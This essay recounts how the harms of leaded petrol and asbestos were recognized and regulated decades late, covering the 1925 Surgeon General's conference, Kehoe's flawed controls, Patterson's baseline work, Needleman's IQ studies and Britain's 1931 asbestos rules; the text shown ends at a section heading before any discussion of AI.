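# Slow technological harms recognized late: leaded petrol, asbestos, tobacco and CFCs, and what they suggest about AI

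## What is a gradual harm, and what does it mean to recognize one late?

Some products injure people or the environment so slowly that whole industries depend on them before anyone can show the damage. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted this of leaded petrol in 1925, two years after American filling stations began selling it. He said lead poisoning would spread so gradually that almost every driver would be burning the fuel before the public or the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) dates the remark to a speech to safety engineers on 21 April, while *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) places it a month later, at a federal conference on the fuel in Washington. He may well have said it twice. He was right that the fuel would spread, and *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) finds that about 90 per cent of American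 petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

Leaded petrol, asbestos, cigarettes and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) all came into mass use before people accepted the harm they did. Leaded petrol contained tetraethyl lead, an additive that stopped engines from "knocking" (igniting their fuel too early). Its exhaust spread lead dust, which damages children's brains and adults' hearts and kidneys. Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that was used in insulation, roofing and brake linings, and its dust scars the lungs and causes cancer. Cigarettes deliver nicotine in smoke that causes lung cancer and heart disease. CFCs are gases that were used to cool refrigerators and propel the spray from aerosol cans. High in the atmosphere, they destroy the ozone that filters ultraviolet light, which leads to more skin cancer. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, developed both the lead additive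 and the first CFCs.

### Terms

A gradual harm is damage that builds up through many small exposures or changes, none of which is alarming alone. Lead poisoning is a clear example. According to Type Investigations (2000), the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to the industrialist Pierre du Pont in December 1922 that lead poisoning often comes from "the daily intake of minute quantities", and asked whether the new lead additive for petrol might be a hazard for that reason.

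Dose is how much of a substance reaches the body and over what period. Workers who made concentrated tetraethyl lead hallucinated and died within days, while motorists were exposed to the same chemical diluted about a thousand to one. Henderson at first overestimated the public's dose, telling newspapers in October 1924 that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania among passers-by. *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994) traces the error to General Motors, which had told Henderson two years earlier that cars would carry the undiluted additive in a second tank. Within days of his first warning, Henderson corrected himself and warned instead of slow poisoning by dust.

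Latency is the time between exposure and the appearance of the harm. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's collection of histories of hazards, contrasts cholera, which has a latency of hours, with asbestos, which has a latency of decades. When latency is long, people exposed before a ban can still fall ill long after it. When Britain decided to ban white asbestos in 1998, forecasters still expected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years, all from past exposure.

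To show that a product has changed anything, an investigator needs a baseline, which is the level of exposure or harm that would exist without the product. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist funded by the lead industry, compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did other jobs in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural in the body and could not be doing much harm. But the plant was contaminated, so the second group had been exposed too. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how independent scientists finally corrected the baseline in the 1960s and 1970s and found that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

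A confounder is a third factor, linked to both the exposure and the harm, that can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. For leaded petrol, the confounder was old house paint. Children who live beside busy inner-city streets often live in old houses with lead paint, so a high level of lead in their blood could have come from paint or exhaust. In 1974 employees of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, concluded that nearly all the lead in the dirt around houses came from paint. Partly in reply, Mielke mapped the soils of Baltimore and found the lead concentrated in the middle of the city. The oldest houses are there too, so that pattern alone could not rule out paint. Later work in Minnesota, which accounted for the age of homes and the flow of traffic, made a stronger case that exhaust was responsible.

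Attribution means showing that a particular product caused a particular harm. Henderson thought that 999 ordinary doctors in 1,000 would fail to recognize lead poisoning in a patient who had inhaled the metal. Attribution is far easier when a product has a signature effect, a harm so rare without the exposure that a few cases point to the cause. For asbestos, that effect is mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Leaded petrol had no signature effect, because a child may learn slowly for many reasons.

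A product is entrenched when jobs, equipment, habits and political interests depend on it, which makes it hard to remove. Henderson anticipated this too. In the longer version of his prediction that Rosner and Markowitz quote, he adds that large numbers of cars will have been sold by the time anyone recognizes the danger. The owner of a car built for leaded fuel has a reason to want the fuel kept on sale.

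A false negative is treating a real hazard as safe, as people did with asbestos for decades. A false positive is treating something safe as a hazard, such as by banning a harmless sweetener. Which mistake a society makes more often depends partly on the burden of proof, the rule for who must produce the evidence. Henderson complained in a private letter that the authorities had so far prohibited nothing until someone proved it had killed a number of people. He wanted makers to prove a substance like tetraethyl lead harmless before they sold it. His rule would have prevented some false negatives but also kept some harmless products off the market.

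### Three delays

"Late" can refer to any of three delays, and the four products were late in different ways. The delay before suspicion runs from a product's first mass use to its first credible early warning. An early warning is a public, reasoned claim by a competent observer that a product may cause serious harm, made before anyone has proved the harm. The delay before proof runs from that warning to evidence that most independent experts accept. The delay before control runs from that evidence to rules that substantially cut exposure.

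| Product | Mass use | First credible warning | Accepted evidence | First effective control | End of use or present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | On sale from 1923; in most US petrol by the 1930s | 1922 in private; 1924–25 in public | 1970s | US rules of 1975 and 1986 | Gone from road fuel in every country by 2021; many small aircraft still burn it |
| Asbestos | Second half of the 19th century | 1898 | About 1930 for lung scarring; 1955–60 for cancers | 1970s to 1990s, varying by country | Illegal in the EU and many other countries; still mined and sold elsewhere |
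| Cigarettes | Early 20th century | 1930s | 1950s, and 1964 at the latest | From about 1970, piecemeal | Still on sale |
| CFCs | From the 1930s | 1974 | 1985–88 | Treaty of 1987 | Almost all production ended by 2010 |

Several of these dates are open to dispute. The first warning about leaded petrol is usually dated to 1925, but the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service in October 1922, four months before the first sale, that the additive was a "serious menace". His letter shows what the government knew, but it was not public, so it doesn't count as an early warning in the sense used here. Henderson's corrected statement to the newspapers in late 1924 does count, which puts the delay before public suspicion at under two years. There was no such delay within the government.

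The end of the lead story is harder to date. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit on 23 February 1972, when few published studies supported one. Such studies could hardly have come much earlier, because the means to measure small quantities of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. The first large cut in exposure came instead because new American cars from 1975 needed catalytic converters to clean up other pollutants, and lead ruined the converters. Herbert Needleman's study linking lead in children's teeth to poorer learning appeared in 1979. Measured strictly, the delay before control was therefore roughly zero for leaded petrol, and nearly all of the half century since Henderson spoke counts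 as delay before proof.

Kovarik writes that leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, whereas Mielke describes 1 January 1986 as the start of a rapid phase-down. Mielke's description is safer, since the full US ban on road use took effect only in 1996. Lead has now been removed from car fuel in all countries, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* credits two United Nations bodies with completing the removal.

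Asbestos causes more than one disease, so the date when experts "knew" it was harmful depends on the disease. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported injury from the dust in 1898. Investigators established the lung scarring about thirty years later and the cancers only in the 1950s and around 1960. The start of its use is also hard to date precisely. The European Environment Agency puts it around the 1850s, but large-scale mining began nearer 1880.

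The row for cigarettes is the least exact. A few doctors suspected a link with cancer before the 1930s. The first large statistical studies came out in 1950, but some prominent statisticians did not accept the link for years afterwards. A reasonable latest date for recognition is therefore 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The start of control is also hard to date, because taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws arrived one at a time, and differently in each country.

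CFCs only partly fit the phrase "recognized decades late." Manufacturers had been making them for over forty years when two chemists raised the ozone question in 1974, although the European Environment Agency acknowledges that some people think earlier clues were missed. Governments then acted quickly. According to the agency, the United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited production, in 1987, while some of the measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs were still coming in. Thirteen years from warning to treaty is short compared with the 50 to 70 years that Needleman and Gee count between Henderson's warning and the phase-outs of leaded petrol, or the hundred years between Deane's report and the British decision on asbestos.

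Almost all of the delay in recognizing the harm from CFCs came before anyone suspected it. For forty years there were no critics to listen to, but measuring where the gases went after they were released might have shortened the delay.

### The *Late lessons* reports

Much of the modern discussion of these histories goes back to two volumes from the European Environment Agency. The first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), contains fourteen case studies, including asbestos and CFCs. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were by then understood well enough to judge how governments and others had dealt with them. They mentioned lead as a further example but did not include a case study of leaded petrol.

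The editors asked every author when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others did or failed to do about it, what that cost or saved and for whom, and what later decision-makers can learn. They wanted to find out whether the past could help prevent or reduce future harm without stifling innovation or compromising science, and they wanted the conclusions to respect "the spirit of the times" rather than rely on hindsight.

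Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg, who wrote on asbestos with Gee, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The editors disclosed this involvement, which gave the chapters first-hand knowledge but also meant that people who had helped uncover a hazard were judging those who had been slow to act on it.

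The editors drew twelve lessons from the cases, such as monitoring health and the environment over the long term and acting to reduce potential harm once there are reasonable grounds for concern. The preface suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. This describes asbestos after 1930 fairly well but CFCs before 1974 poorly, because no government then had any information about ozone loss to act on.

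The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, tobacco, and newer, still contested subjects such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. Its editor and editorial team chose the topics with an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an international academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. Authors now had seven questions to follow, and outside experts reviewed the chapters.

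The 2013 volume also tried to fill a gap that the European Environment Agency had admitted in 2001. Every case in the first volume was a false negative, so every warning in it had turned out to be right. The editors had looked for false positives and invited industry representatives to submit some. The people who recommended one American list of about 25 declined to submit even their strongest half-dozen, which left the editors with a couple of possible candidates, including the "millennium bug" in computers. For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner wrote a chapter on false alarms. The agency describes it as an examination of about 80 potential cases, and the volume's introduction concludes that genuine false positives are rare compared with false negatives.

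## Why did leaded petrol stay on sale for half a century after the warnings of 1925?

Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, wanted engines that wasted less fuel. He estimated that cars of the 1920s used only about 5 per cent of the energy in petrol. An engine wastes less if the piston squeezes the petrol and air into a smaller space before the spark lights them, which is known as raising the compression. But high-compression engines knocked when they worked hard. Kettering explained in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) that the mixture was burning sixty or seventy times faster than normal, with a noise that drivers took for a fault. From 1916 he and his assistant Thomas Midgley tried one additive after another. On 9 December 1921, according to Kovarik, they found that two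 to four grams of tetraethyl lead, costing about a cent, stopped the knock in a gallon of petrol.

They already knew of another remedy for engine knock. Two months earlier Midgley had driven a high-compression car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on petrol mixed with 30 per cent alcohol. He told the meeting that alcohol burned cleanly and did not knock, and that farm waste could supply enough of it to run every car in the country. But Needleman and Gee report that it cost two dollars a gallon.

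By April 1925 General Motors had invested in tetraethyl lead, and Midgley told the American Chemical Society that it was the only material available for reducing knock. He knew this was untrue, because his own 1922 paper had listed alcohol and benzene as alternatives. A government report of May 1925 described alcohol blends in routine use in two dozen countries. Kettering was more careful that month. He granted that alcohols allowed high compression without knock, but said that ordinary petrol, which made up most of the supply, did not. Nobody asked him why oil companies couldn't blend alcohol into petrol.

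It is harder to say whether alcohol could have competed on price. At Midgley's price of two dollars a gallon, the alcohol in a 20 per cent blend would have cost 40 cents per gallon of fuel, compared with one cent for lead. But a correspondent at Ford wrote in August 1925 that producers could make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon, which would have cut that cost to between 2 and 4 cents. The alcohol also replaced some of the petrol, which offset part of its cost. General Motors and its partners, who held the patents on the use of lead in fuel, also stood to profit from it. Midgley calculated in 1923 that they could earn 3 cents a gallon on a fifth of the market, or about $36 million a year.

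### The conference of May 1925

The public first heard of tetraethyl lead when workers making it died. In late October 1924, five workers at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 of the other 44 fell ill with tremors and hallucinations. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at plants run by DuPont and General Motors. Rosner and Markowitz count at least eleven dead across the three sites, while Kovarik counts nineteen. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol.

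The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the US Bureau of Mines published a report that found little danger to the public from exhaust. General Motors had paid for the work, and the contract let the Ethyl Corporation approve the results before publication. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard professor of industrial medicine, objected that the experimenters had kept the animals' cages so well ventilated that lead dust could not build up. Ethyl suspended sales in early May 1925, and on 20 May more than a hundred people met in Washington at the invitation of Surgeon General Hugh Cumming. He began by admitting that no federal law would let him stop sales even if the fuel proved harmful.

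Both sides accepted that the concentrated additive had killed factory workers, and neither could identify a motorist poisoned by the diluted fuel. They disagreed about what to do until more was known about the fuel's effects.

Yandell Henderson, the Yale physiologist, had measured carbon monoxide in New York traffic with a colleague, and he used the results to estimate how much lead the same exhaust would carry. He calculated that a man on a busy street would breathe in about half a milligram of lead in ten hours. One authority on poisons put the daily dose that would almost certainly cause poisoning at one milligram, and many painters and printers already carried nearly as much lead as their bodies could bear. David Edsall, a Harvard dean who had studied lead poisoning for years, thought a century of experience with lead dust had shown that there was a hazard. He thought the only open question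 was its size, which would take long and careful study to determine. Hamilton asked how anyone could control a whole country as one controls a factory. She urged the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done during the war after a solvent for aircraft fabric killed twelve workers.

The fuel's defenders had evidence of their own. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health wrote to the health commissioners of thirteen cities in the state, where the fuel had first gone on sale. Eleven replied, and none knew of anyone it had made ill. He thought 27 months of public use should have brought some poisonings to light. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health officer, sent people to interview 170 men who handled the fuel or the concentrate, most of whom had spilled it on themselves. Nine had been sick at some time, but none could attribute it to the petrol. Such surveys could rule out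 an epidemic of acute poisoning, but they were almost useless for detecting a poison that accumulates over years and whose early signs, as Henderson replied, nearly every doctor would miss.

Hayhurst was less confident in private. A week before the conference, he had agreed in a letter that lead had no business in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". He was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, which few people knew.

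Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, made the economic case openly. The country was worried about running out of oil, and he called leaded petrol an "apparent gift of God" that might make each gallon go 50 per cent further. He said it would be a blunder to abandon the fuel over fears, and that only proof should stop it. Robert Kehoe, the industry's toxicologist, had already promised that if anyone showed the fuel was an actual hazard to the public, the company would stop distributing it "from that moment". Until then, he said, the company would not discard something so useful on the basis of opinions.

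*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) draws on work by Alan Loeb to explain why Ethyl risked so little by making this promise. If the fuel was safe, Ethyl had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the company could keep selling it for the decades that proof would take, while the public bore the harm. The promise would have been fair if someone had been obliged to look for the proof.

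M. D. Touart, a doctor who had treated survivors of the Bayway accident, wanted the opposite rule, under which the fuel would be withheld until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. No study can show that for any substance. Edsall's demand for prolonged study was easier to meet, and the conference seemed to adopt it. The delegates asked Cumming to appoint a committee of experts and to pay for its work entirely from public funds.

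### Seven months and 252 men

The committee reported in January 1926. Its investigators had examined 252 men, most of them in Dayton and Cincinnati. They compared 77 drivers of cars that burned leaded petrol with 36 whose cars did not, and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it with 21 who did not. They also examined 61 men from two factories with heavy lead dust as a further comparison. They found some damaged red blood cells and slight storage of lead, but no obvious poisoning, and the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban.

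The committee knew that its conclusion rested on little evidence. It wrote that it had studied few people for a short time, that conditions could become very different if the fuel came into wide use, and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease in susceptible people. None of the five groups it studied included children.

The committee also lacked a sound estimate of how much lead the public would breathe. One member, Reid Hunt, estimated about 0.02 micrograms in a cubic metre of street air, based on a test in Ethyl's own laboratory that seemed to show 70 per cent of the lead staying inside the engine. Henderson's calculation for a crowded avenue implies more than 100 micrograms. In 1977, after refiners had begun to cut the lead in petrol, the air of Philadelphia contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms. City air differs from the air of a packed street, but Hunt's estimate looks far too low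 and Henderson's far too high. A few weeks of roadside measurements in a city where the fuel was on sale would have narrowed the gap.

The committee urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General and said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", but it did. Kehoe advised that the industry should pay because there was no immediate danger, and Nriagu reports that the Public Health Service accepted this and refused to fund more work. For about forty years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for nearly all studies of the subject, most of them by Kehoe in a laboratory that the industry had built for him. The committee had also left out a recommendation by one of its members, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, to keep searching for a less poisonous additive.

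Leaded petrol stayed on sale mainly because the 1925 conference left critics to prove that it was harmful, and the government then declined to fund the only kind of study that could have proved it.

### Kehoe's controls and Patterson's baseline

Kehoe did look for harm, but he had no unexposed group to compare his subjects with. In his first experiment, on guinea pigs, the animals he had painted with leaded petrol contained almost the same amount of lead as those he had left alone. Someone had stored returned cans of the concentrate in the same room, and dust from them had reached every cage. Kehoe described this frankly to the conference and concluded that the experiment was spoiled.

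Kehoe found the same pattern in people but interpreted it differently. To find men who had never been near leaded petrol, he went to an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had yet sold it, and asked each man about his past jobs. Tests found lead in all of the first ten. Edsall told the conference that this had to be a technical error, since careful work had found lead to be unusual in ordinary people. His Harvard colleague Joseph Aub had examined the bones of 26 people after amputations and found lead in only seven. Later measurements suggest that Kehoe was right that ordinary Americans carried lead, but his explanation for it was wrong.

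A control group shows what an exposure does only if its members haven't been exposed. In an invented example, a person untouched by industry carries 1 unit of lead. Paint, pipes, food and smoke have raised everyone in a city to 500 units, and handling tetraethyl lead adds another 100. A researcher who compares the handlers with their neighbours finds 600 units against 500, a modest difference, even though the handlers carry 600 times as much lead as a person untouched by industry. If 500 units is already enough to dull the mind or damage the kidneys, the neighbours are ill too, and the comparison shows no effect on health.

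Kehoe's "unexposed" workers at the Dayton plant failed as controls for this reason, and according to Needleman and Gee he eventually conceded the point. He then went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from traffic and factories, and found lead in the villagers' food, utensils and excreta too. He took this as confirmation that lead was a natural part of the body. But lead can also reach people through sources other than exhaust and factory smoke, such as pottery glazes. Finding it everywhere could mean that it occurred naturally or that people had spread it. Kehoe also assumed that a natural amount must be harmless, which doesn't follow either.

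On this basis he built a theory that doctors used for decades. He held that the body naturally takes in lead and gets rid of it, and that lead does no harm below a threshold. He set the threshold where noticeable symptoms began, at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, so a child with no visible symptoms did not count as poisoned.

To test whether the typical level was natural, someone had to measure lead in material that industry had not reached, without adding any in the laboratory. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, learned to do this while working out the age of the Earth from the lead that uranium leaves behind as it decays in meteorites. Stray lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept spoiling the samples. After he found ways to exclude it, he calculated an age of 4.5 billion years. He also realized that earlier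 chemists had mistaken their own contamination for the natural background.

In a long 1965 article in the *Archives of Environmental Health*, Patterson argued that the northern hemisphere's air held about a thousand times its natural amount of lead. He also argued that researchers should call common lead levels "typical" rather than "normal", and keep "natural" for levels from before human pollution. Kehoe, who reviewed the manuscript for the journal, thought it naive and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

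Greenland ice gave the best check on how much lead was natural. Snow there traps lead from the air, and each year's fall buries the last, so a drilled core holds a dated record that goes back to long before motor cars. Patterson and his colleagues found far more lead in the upper layers than in those from before the industrial revolution. They estimated that modern bodies held about 600 times as much lead as pre-industrial ones. Even old ice does not always show the natural level, though. A later study found four times that level in layers from Greek and Roman times, because ancient smelters had also polluted the hemisphere.

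Patterson had shown that Kehoe never had an unexposed group, but not that lead at typical levels made anybody ill. He suspected that it did, and in 1966 he told a Senate committee that harm rises gradually with dose instead of starting at a threshold. Testing this idea required a way to compare children who all looked healthy.

### Teeth and test scores

Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist who studied lead in children, saw that blood mainly reflects recent exposure, while teeth store lead for years. Children also shed their milk teeth at about the age they start school. With public money that became available after 1970, he and his colleagues collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. They asked teachers, who did not know the lead levels, to rate the children's behaviour in class. Then they gave intelligence tests to 58 children with high levels of lead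 in their teeth and 100 with low levels.

In the 1979 paper, the high-lead children scored 4 to 5 points lower on average, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the parents' social position. Teachers also reported more distraction and disorder as lead rose. None of the children had been treated for lead poisoning. The study could not prove by itself that lead caused these differences, because families whose children swallow more lead may also differ in ways that nobody measured. The industry pressed this objection hard.

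It also attacked Needleman. In 1982 a scientist who worked with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data. Advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined the charge and dismissed it. In 1991 the National Institutes of Health opened an inquiry into his conduct, which Kovarik says was first suggested by a law firm that represented Ethyl. That inquiry cleared him too. By then other researchers had repeated the finding in several countries. The best evidence no longer depends on Needleman's paper. In a pooled analysis of seven groups of children, published in 2005, IQ fell by about 6 points as blood lead rose from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by a smaller amount from 10 to 20. Most of the damage was happening well below Kehoe's threshold of 60.

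The industry dismissed a loss of 5 IQ points as trivial. It nearly is for one child, whose score can vary by that much from one test to the next, but it is a large change for a population because of how scores are distributed. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 per cent of children score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If every child loses 5 points, the whole curve shifts down by 5 points without changing shape.

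| Share of all children | Average of 100 | Average of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 85 to 115 | 68.3% | 65.6% |
| Above 130 | 2.3% | 1.0% |

If every child loses five IQ points, the number with scores near the average hardly changes, but the number below 70 doubles and the number above 130 falls by more than half. The children who newly fall below 70 are those who would have scored between 70 and 75. The curve is so steep there that this band holds slightly more children than the whole range below it. In a country with 10 million children, about 250,000 more would score below 70, and no parent or teacher could tell which of the children below 70 would have scored higher without lead. Assuming an equal loss is a simplification, but an uneven loss with the same average would also change the extremes more than the middle.

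### The phase-out

Refiners began taking lead out of American petrol because it ruins catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut emissions of three other pollutants by 90 per cent, and General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, chose the converter to meet that target. EPA officials feared that lead would return if someone invented a converter that tolerated it, and wanted a separate rule to protect health. In December 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content of petrol from about 2.2 grams a gallon to 0.5 grams over five years.

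Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing, as Kehoe had in 1925, that nobody had shown that lead in the air had poisoned anyone. A panel of judges set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious", but the full appeals court reversed that decision in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). The court held that the Clean Air Act was precautionary, so the agency could act on a risk before anyone had proved actual harm. It also allowed the agency to count lead from petrol together with lead from every other source, which mattered because lead accumulates. The decision shifted the burden of proof half a century after Henderson and Touart had asked for it, and three years before Needleman's paper came out.

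Between 1976 and 1980 the lead that refiners used in petrol fell by about 50 per cent and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent, which settled most of the remaining argument about exposure. Old paint could not explain the fall, since it was still on the walls. If nothing else had changed, petrol must have supplied about three-quarters of the lead in people's blood. That share is probably too high, because canners were giving up lead solder in the same period, although bones release old lead for years and would have slowed the fall. By Kehoe's figures, breathing supplied only about an eighth of a person's daily lead intake, so halving the lead in exhaust should have reduced intake by about 6 per cent. He had not counted the exhaust lead that people swallowed with dust and food.

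The decline continued. Needleman and Gee report that an average American child had 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000.

Europe followed a similar course, though luck played a larger part. West Germany cut the lead in its petrol in 1972 and again in 1976, while Britain, which had the continent's largest additive factory, moved slowly. In 1980 a British government committee could not reach a clear conclusion on whether small amounts of lead affected children's intelligence. A public campaign changed the government's mind in 1983. At the same time, Germans were growing alarmed about dying forests and wanted cars fitted with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The two governments joined forces, and a European directive of 1985 required every member state to offer unleaded petrol. Nigel Haigh, who tells this history in Needleman and Gee's chapter, asks what would have happened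 if someone had invented a converter that tolerated lead.

Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. Estimates of the fuel's cost vary widely because they depend on the dollar value economists assign to an IQ point. One 2002 estimate for the United States put the value of the recovery in children's intelligence since the 1970s at between $100 billion and $300 billion for each year's births, though part of that recovery came from removing lead from food cans and paint. Lead also remains in city soil, where children are still exposed to it.

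Aircraft are the main exception. In 1925 a navy commander, E. E. Wilson, told the Washington conference that leaded petrol was the only satisfactory aviation fuel he had. The American ban of 1996 covered only road vehicles, and many small piston-engined planes still burn leaded fuel in 2026. In 2024 Congress required airports that were selling it to continue until the end of 2030, unless they can offer an approved unleaded replacement sooner.

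## Why did asbestos kill for a century after a factory inspector reported the danger?

Asbestos should have been an easier case than leaded petrol, because the first people it harmed worked in a small number of factories, where an inspector could have counted them. Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, reported their injuries in 1898, less than twenty years after large-scale mining began in Quebec. Yet Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999, and in November 2026 the US government was still in court over a ban on some of its uses.

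### What the fibres do

Asbestos splits lengthwise into ever finer fibres that resist heat and acid, which makes it useful but also dangerous to breathe. A strand as thick as a human hair contains about two million of the finest fibres, according to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*. These can travel deep into the lungs and stay there for years.

Asbestos fibres cause three main diseases. In asbestosis, scar tissue grows between the air sacs wherever the dust has settled. The lungs have a large reserve of capacity, so workers usually notice nothing until the scarring has used it up, often after ten years or more in the dust. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after the first exposure. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the fibres keep the tissue inflamed, damage genes and disturb cell growth and death. Mesothelioma takes about 40 years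 on average to appear, and a few months of exposure can be enough to cause it. One London surgeon died of it at 47. As a student and trainee, he had used tunnels under his hospital where the pipe insulation was damaged.

### Nine deaths that nobody checked

Deane's evidence was that doctors had attributed several workers' lung injuries to their jobs, and that the dust was sharp and jagged, like glass, under a microscope. She wrote that only a comparison of death rates would be convincing, and that she had no time or opportunity to make one. She also warned against being reassured by healthy long-serving workers, since every unhealthy trade has a few people who outlive their workmates.

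A year later Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a man of 33 whose lungs were badly scarred. The man had spent ten years in a carding room, where machines comb the fibre. He said he was the only survivor of the ten people working there when he started, and that the others had all died at around thirty. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry on industrial diseases in 1906, adding that he had only the man's word for it. He also said he had heard that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust, which made the disease less likely. The inquiry left asbestos off its list. Nobody traced the nine workmates, though a clerk with access to death certificates could have done so easily. That same year a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and officials largely ignored him too.

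The British Factory Department surveyed the asbestos industry in 1910–11 and found no serious hazard, then looked again in 1917 and found nothing new. But by 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Insurers could act on weaker evidence because wrongly refusing a worker cost them only a premium.

Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, objects that historians have combined scattered remarks into a warning that nobody at the time could have recognized. In 1899, for example, asbestos took up fewer than six lines of a 536-page report. This is a good reason not to accuse the inspectors of concealing a danger they knew was deadly, but it doesn't explain why no one followed up on Murray's patient.

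Interest revived in 1924, when a pathologist described the scarred lungs of Nellie Kershaw, a worker at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale. She also had tuberculosis, which left doubt about whether asbestos had caused the scarring. In 1928 a Glasgow hospital treated an asbestos worker who had the scarring but not tuberculosis, and the Factory Department finally ordered a proper study.

### The survey of 1930

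Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, examined workers who breathed almost pure asbestos dust, and Charles Price, an engineer, studied how to control the dust. Their *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (1930) excluded 11 people whose earlier jobs might have damaged their lungs. Of the remaining 363, 95 had asbestosis, and the rate rose steeply with time in the job.

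| Years employed | Workers examined | With asbestosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 to 9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10 to 14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15 to 19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Gee and Greenberg give 66 per cent for the longest-serving group, but the original figures give 81 per cent. Merewether deliberately chose many long-serving workers, so the overall rate of one in four was too high for the industry, where he put the rate at just under one in eight. The rates in each row are probably too low, though, because all but one of the people he examined were at work on the day he examined them. He heard of others at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints.

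The survey also helps explain why the disease had gone unnoticed for so long. The industry had grown so quickly that only about one worker in eight had been in it for ten years, so most had not had time to fall ill. Those who did fall ill often left, and doctors easily mistook their illness for tuberculosis.

### Why the 1931 rules failed

Britain responded with the world's first asbestos dust regulations, which came into force in March 1932. Merewether expected the disease to decline greatly within about ten years.

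Merewether had noticed that spinners, who worked in relatively little dust, developed asbestosis later than others, but even among them the rate became high after about 15 years. He concluded that factories would have to reduce dust below the level in the spinning rooms. A committee of three manufacturers and two inspectors worked out the details. It made ordinary spinning the "dust datum", so only dustier processes needed special measures. The trade unions asked for rules that covered every textile process, including spinning, but the official in charge thought this unnecessary and certain to provoke the employers. The standard therefore allowed roughly as much dust as Merewether had judged too high in spinning rooms, where Nellie Kershaw had worked.

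The rules also applied only to factories and workshops, and they exempted occasional exposure and work on board ships. This left out many of the men who cut and fitted insulation, a group that later proved to be in more danger than the workers who made it. Enforcement was weak as well. There were only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968, and in the 1970s a parliamentary ombudsman severely criticized the inspectors for failing to enforce the rules at one Yorkshire factory. Bartrip quotes inspectors who thought firms were obeying the law, which could also explain the low number of prosecutions.

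Bartrip argues that the rules made the industry safer. Recorded asbestosis deaths doubled between 1931 and 1957, while asbestos imports grew more than sevenfold. But people who died in 1957 had mostly breathed the dust decades earlier, when imports were much smaller, and most of those the 1957 imports would harm were not yet ill. In *Rejoinder*, a later reply to critics, Bartrip accepts that the rules covered too few processes and people and set too weak a dust standard, but says this is clear only with hindsight. That may be true of the cancers, but the 1930 report already showed the problem with the spinning standard.

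### Doll's study and the "latency lacuna"

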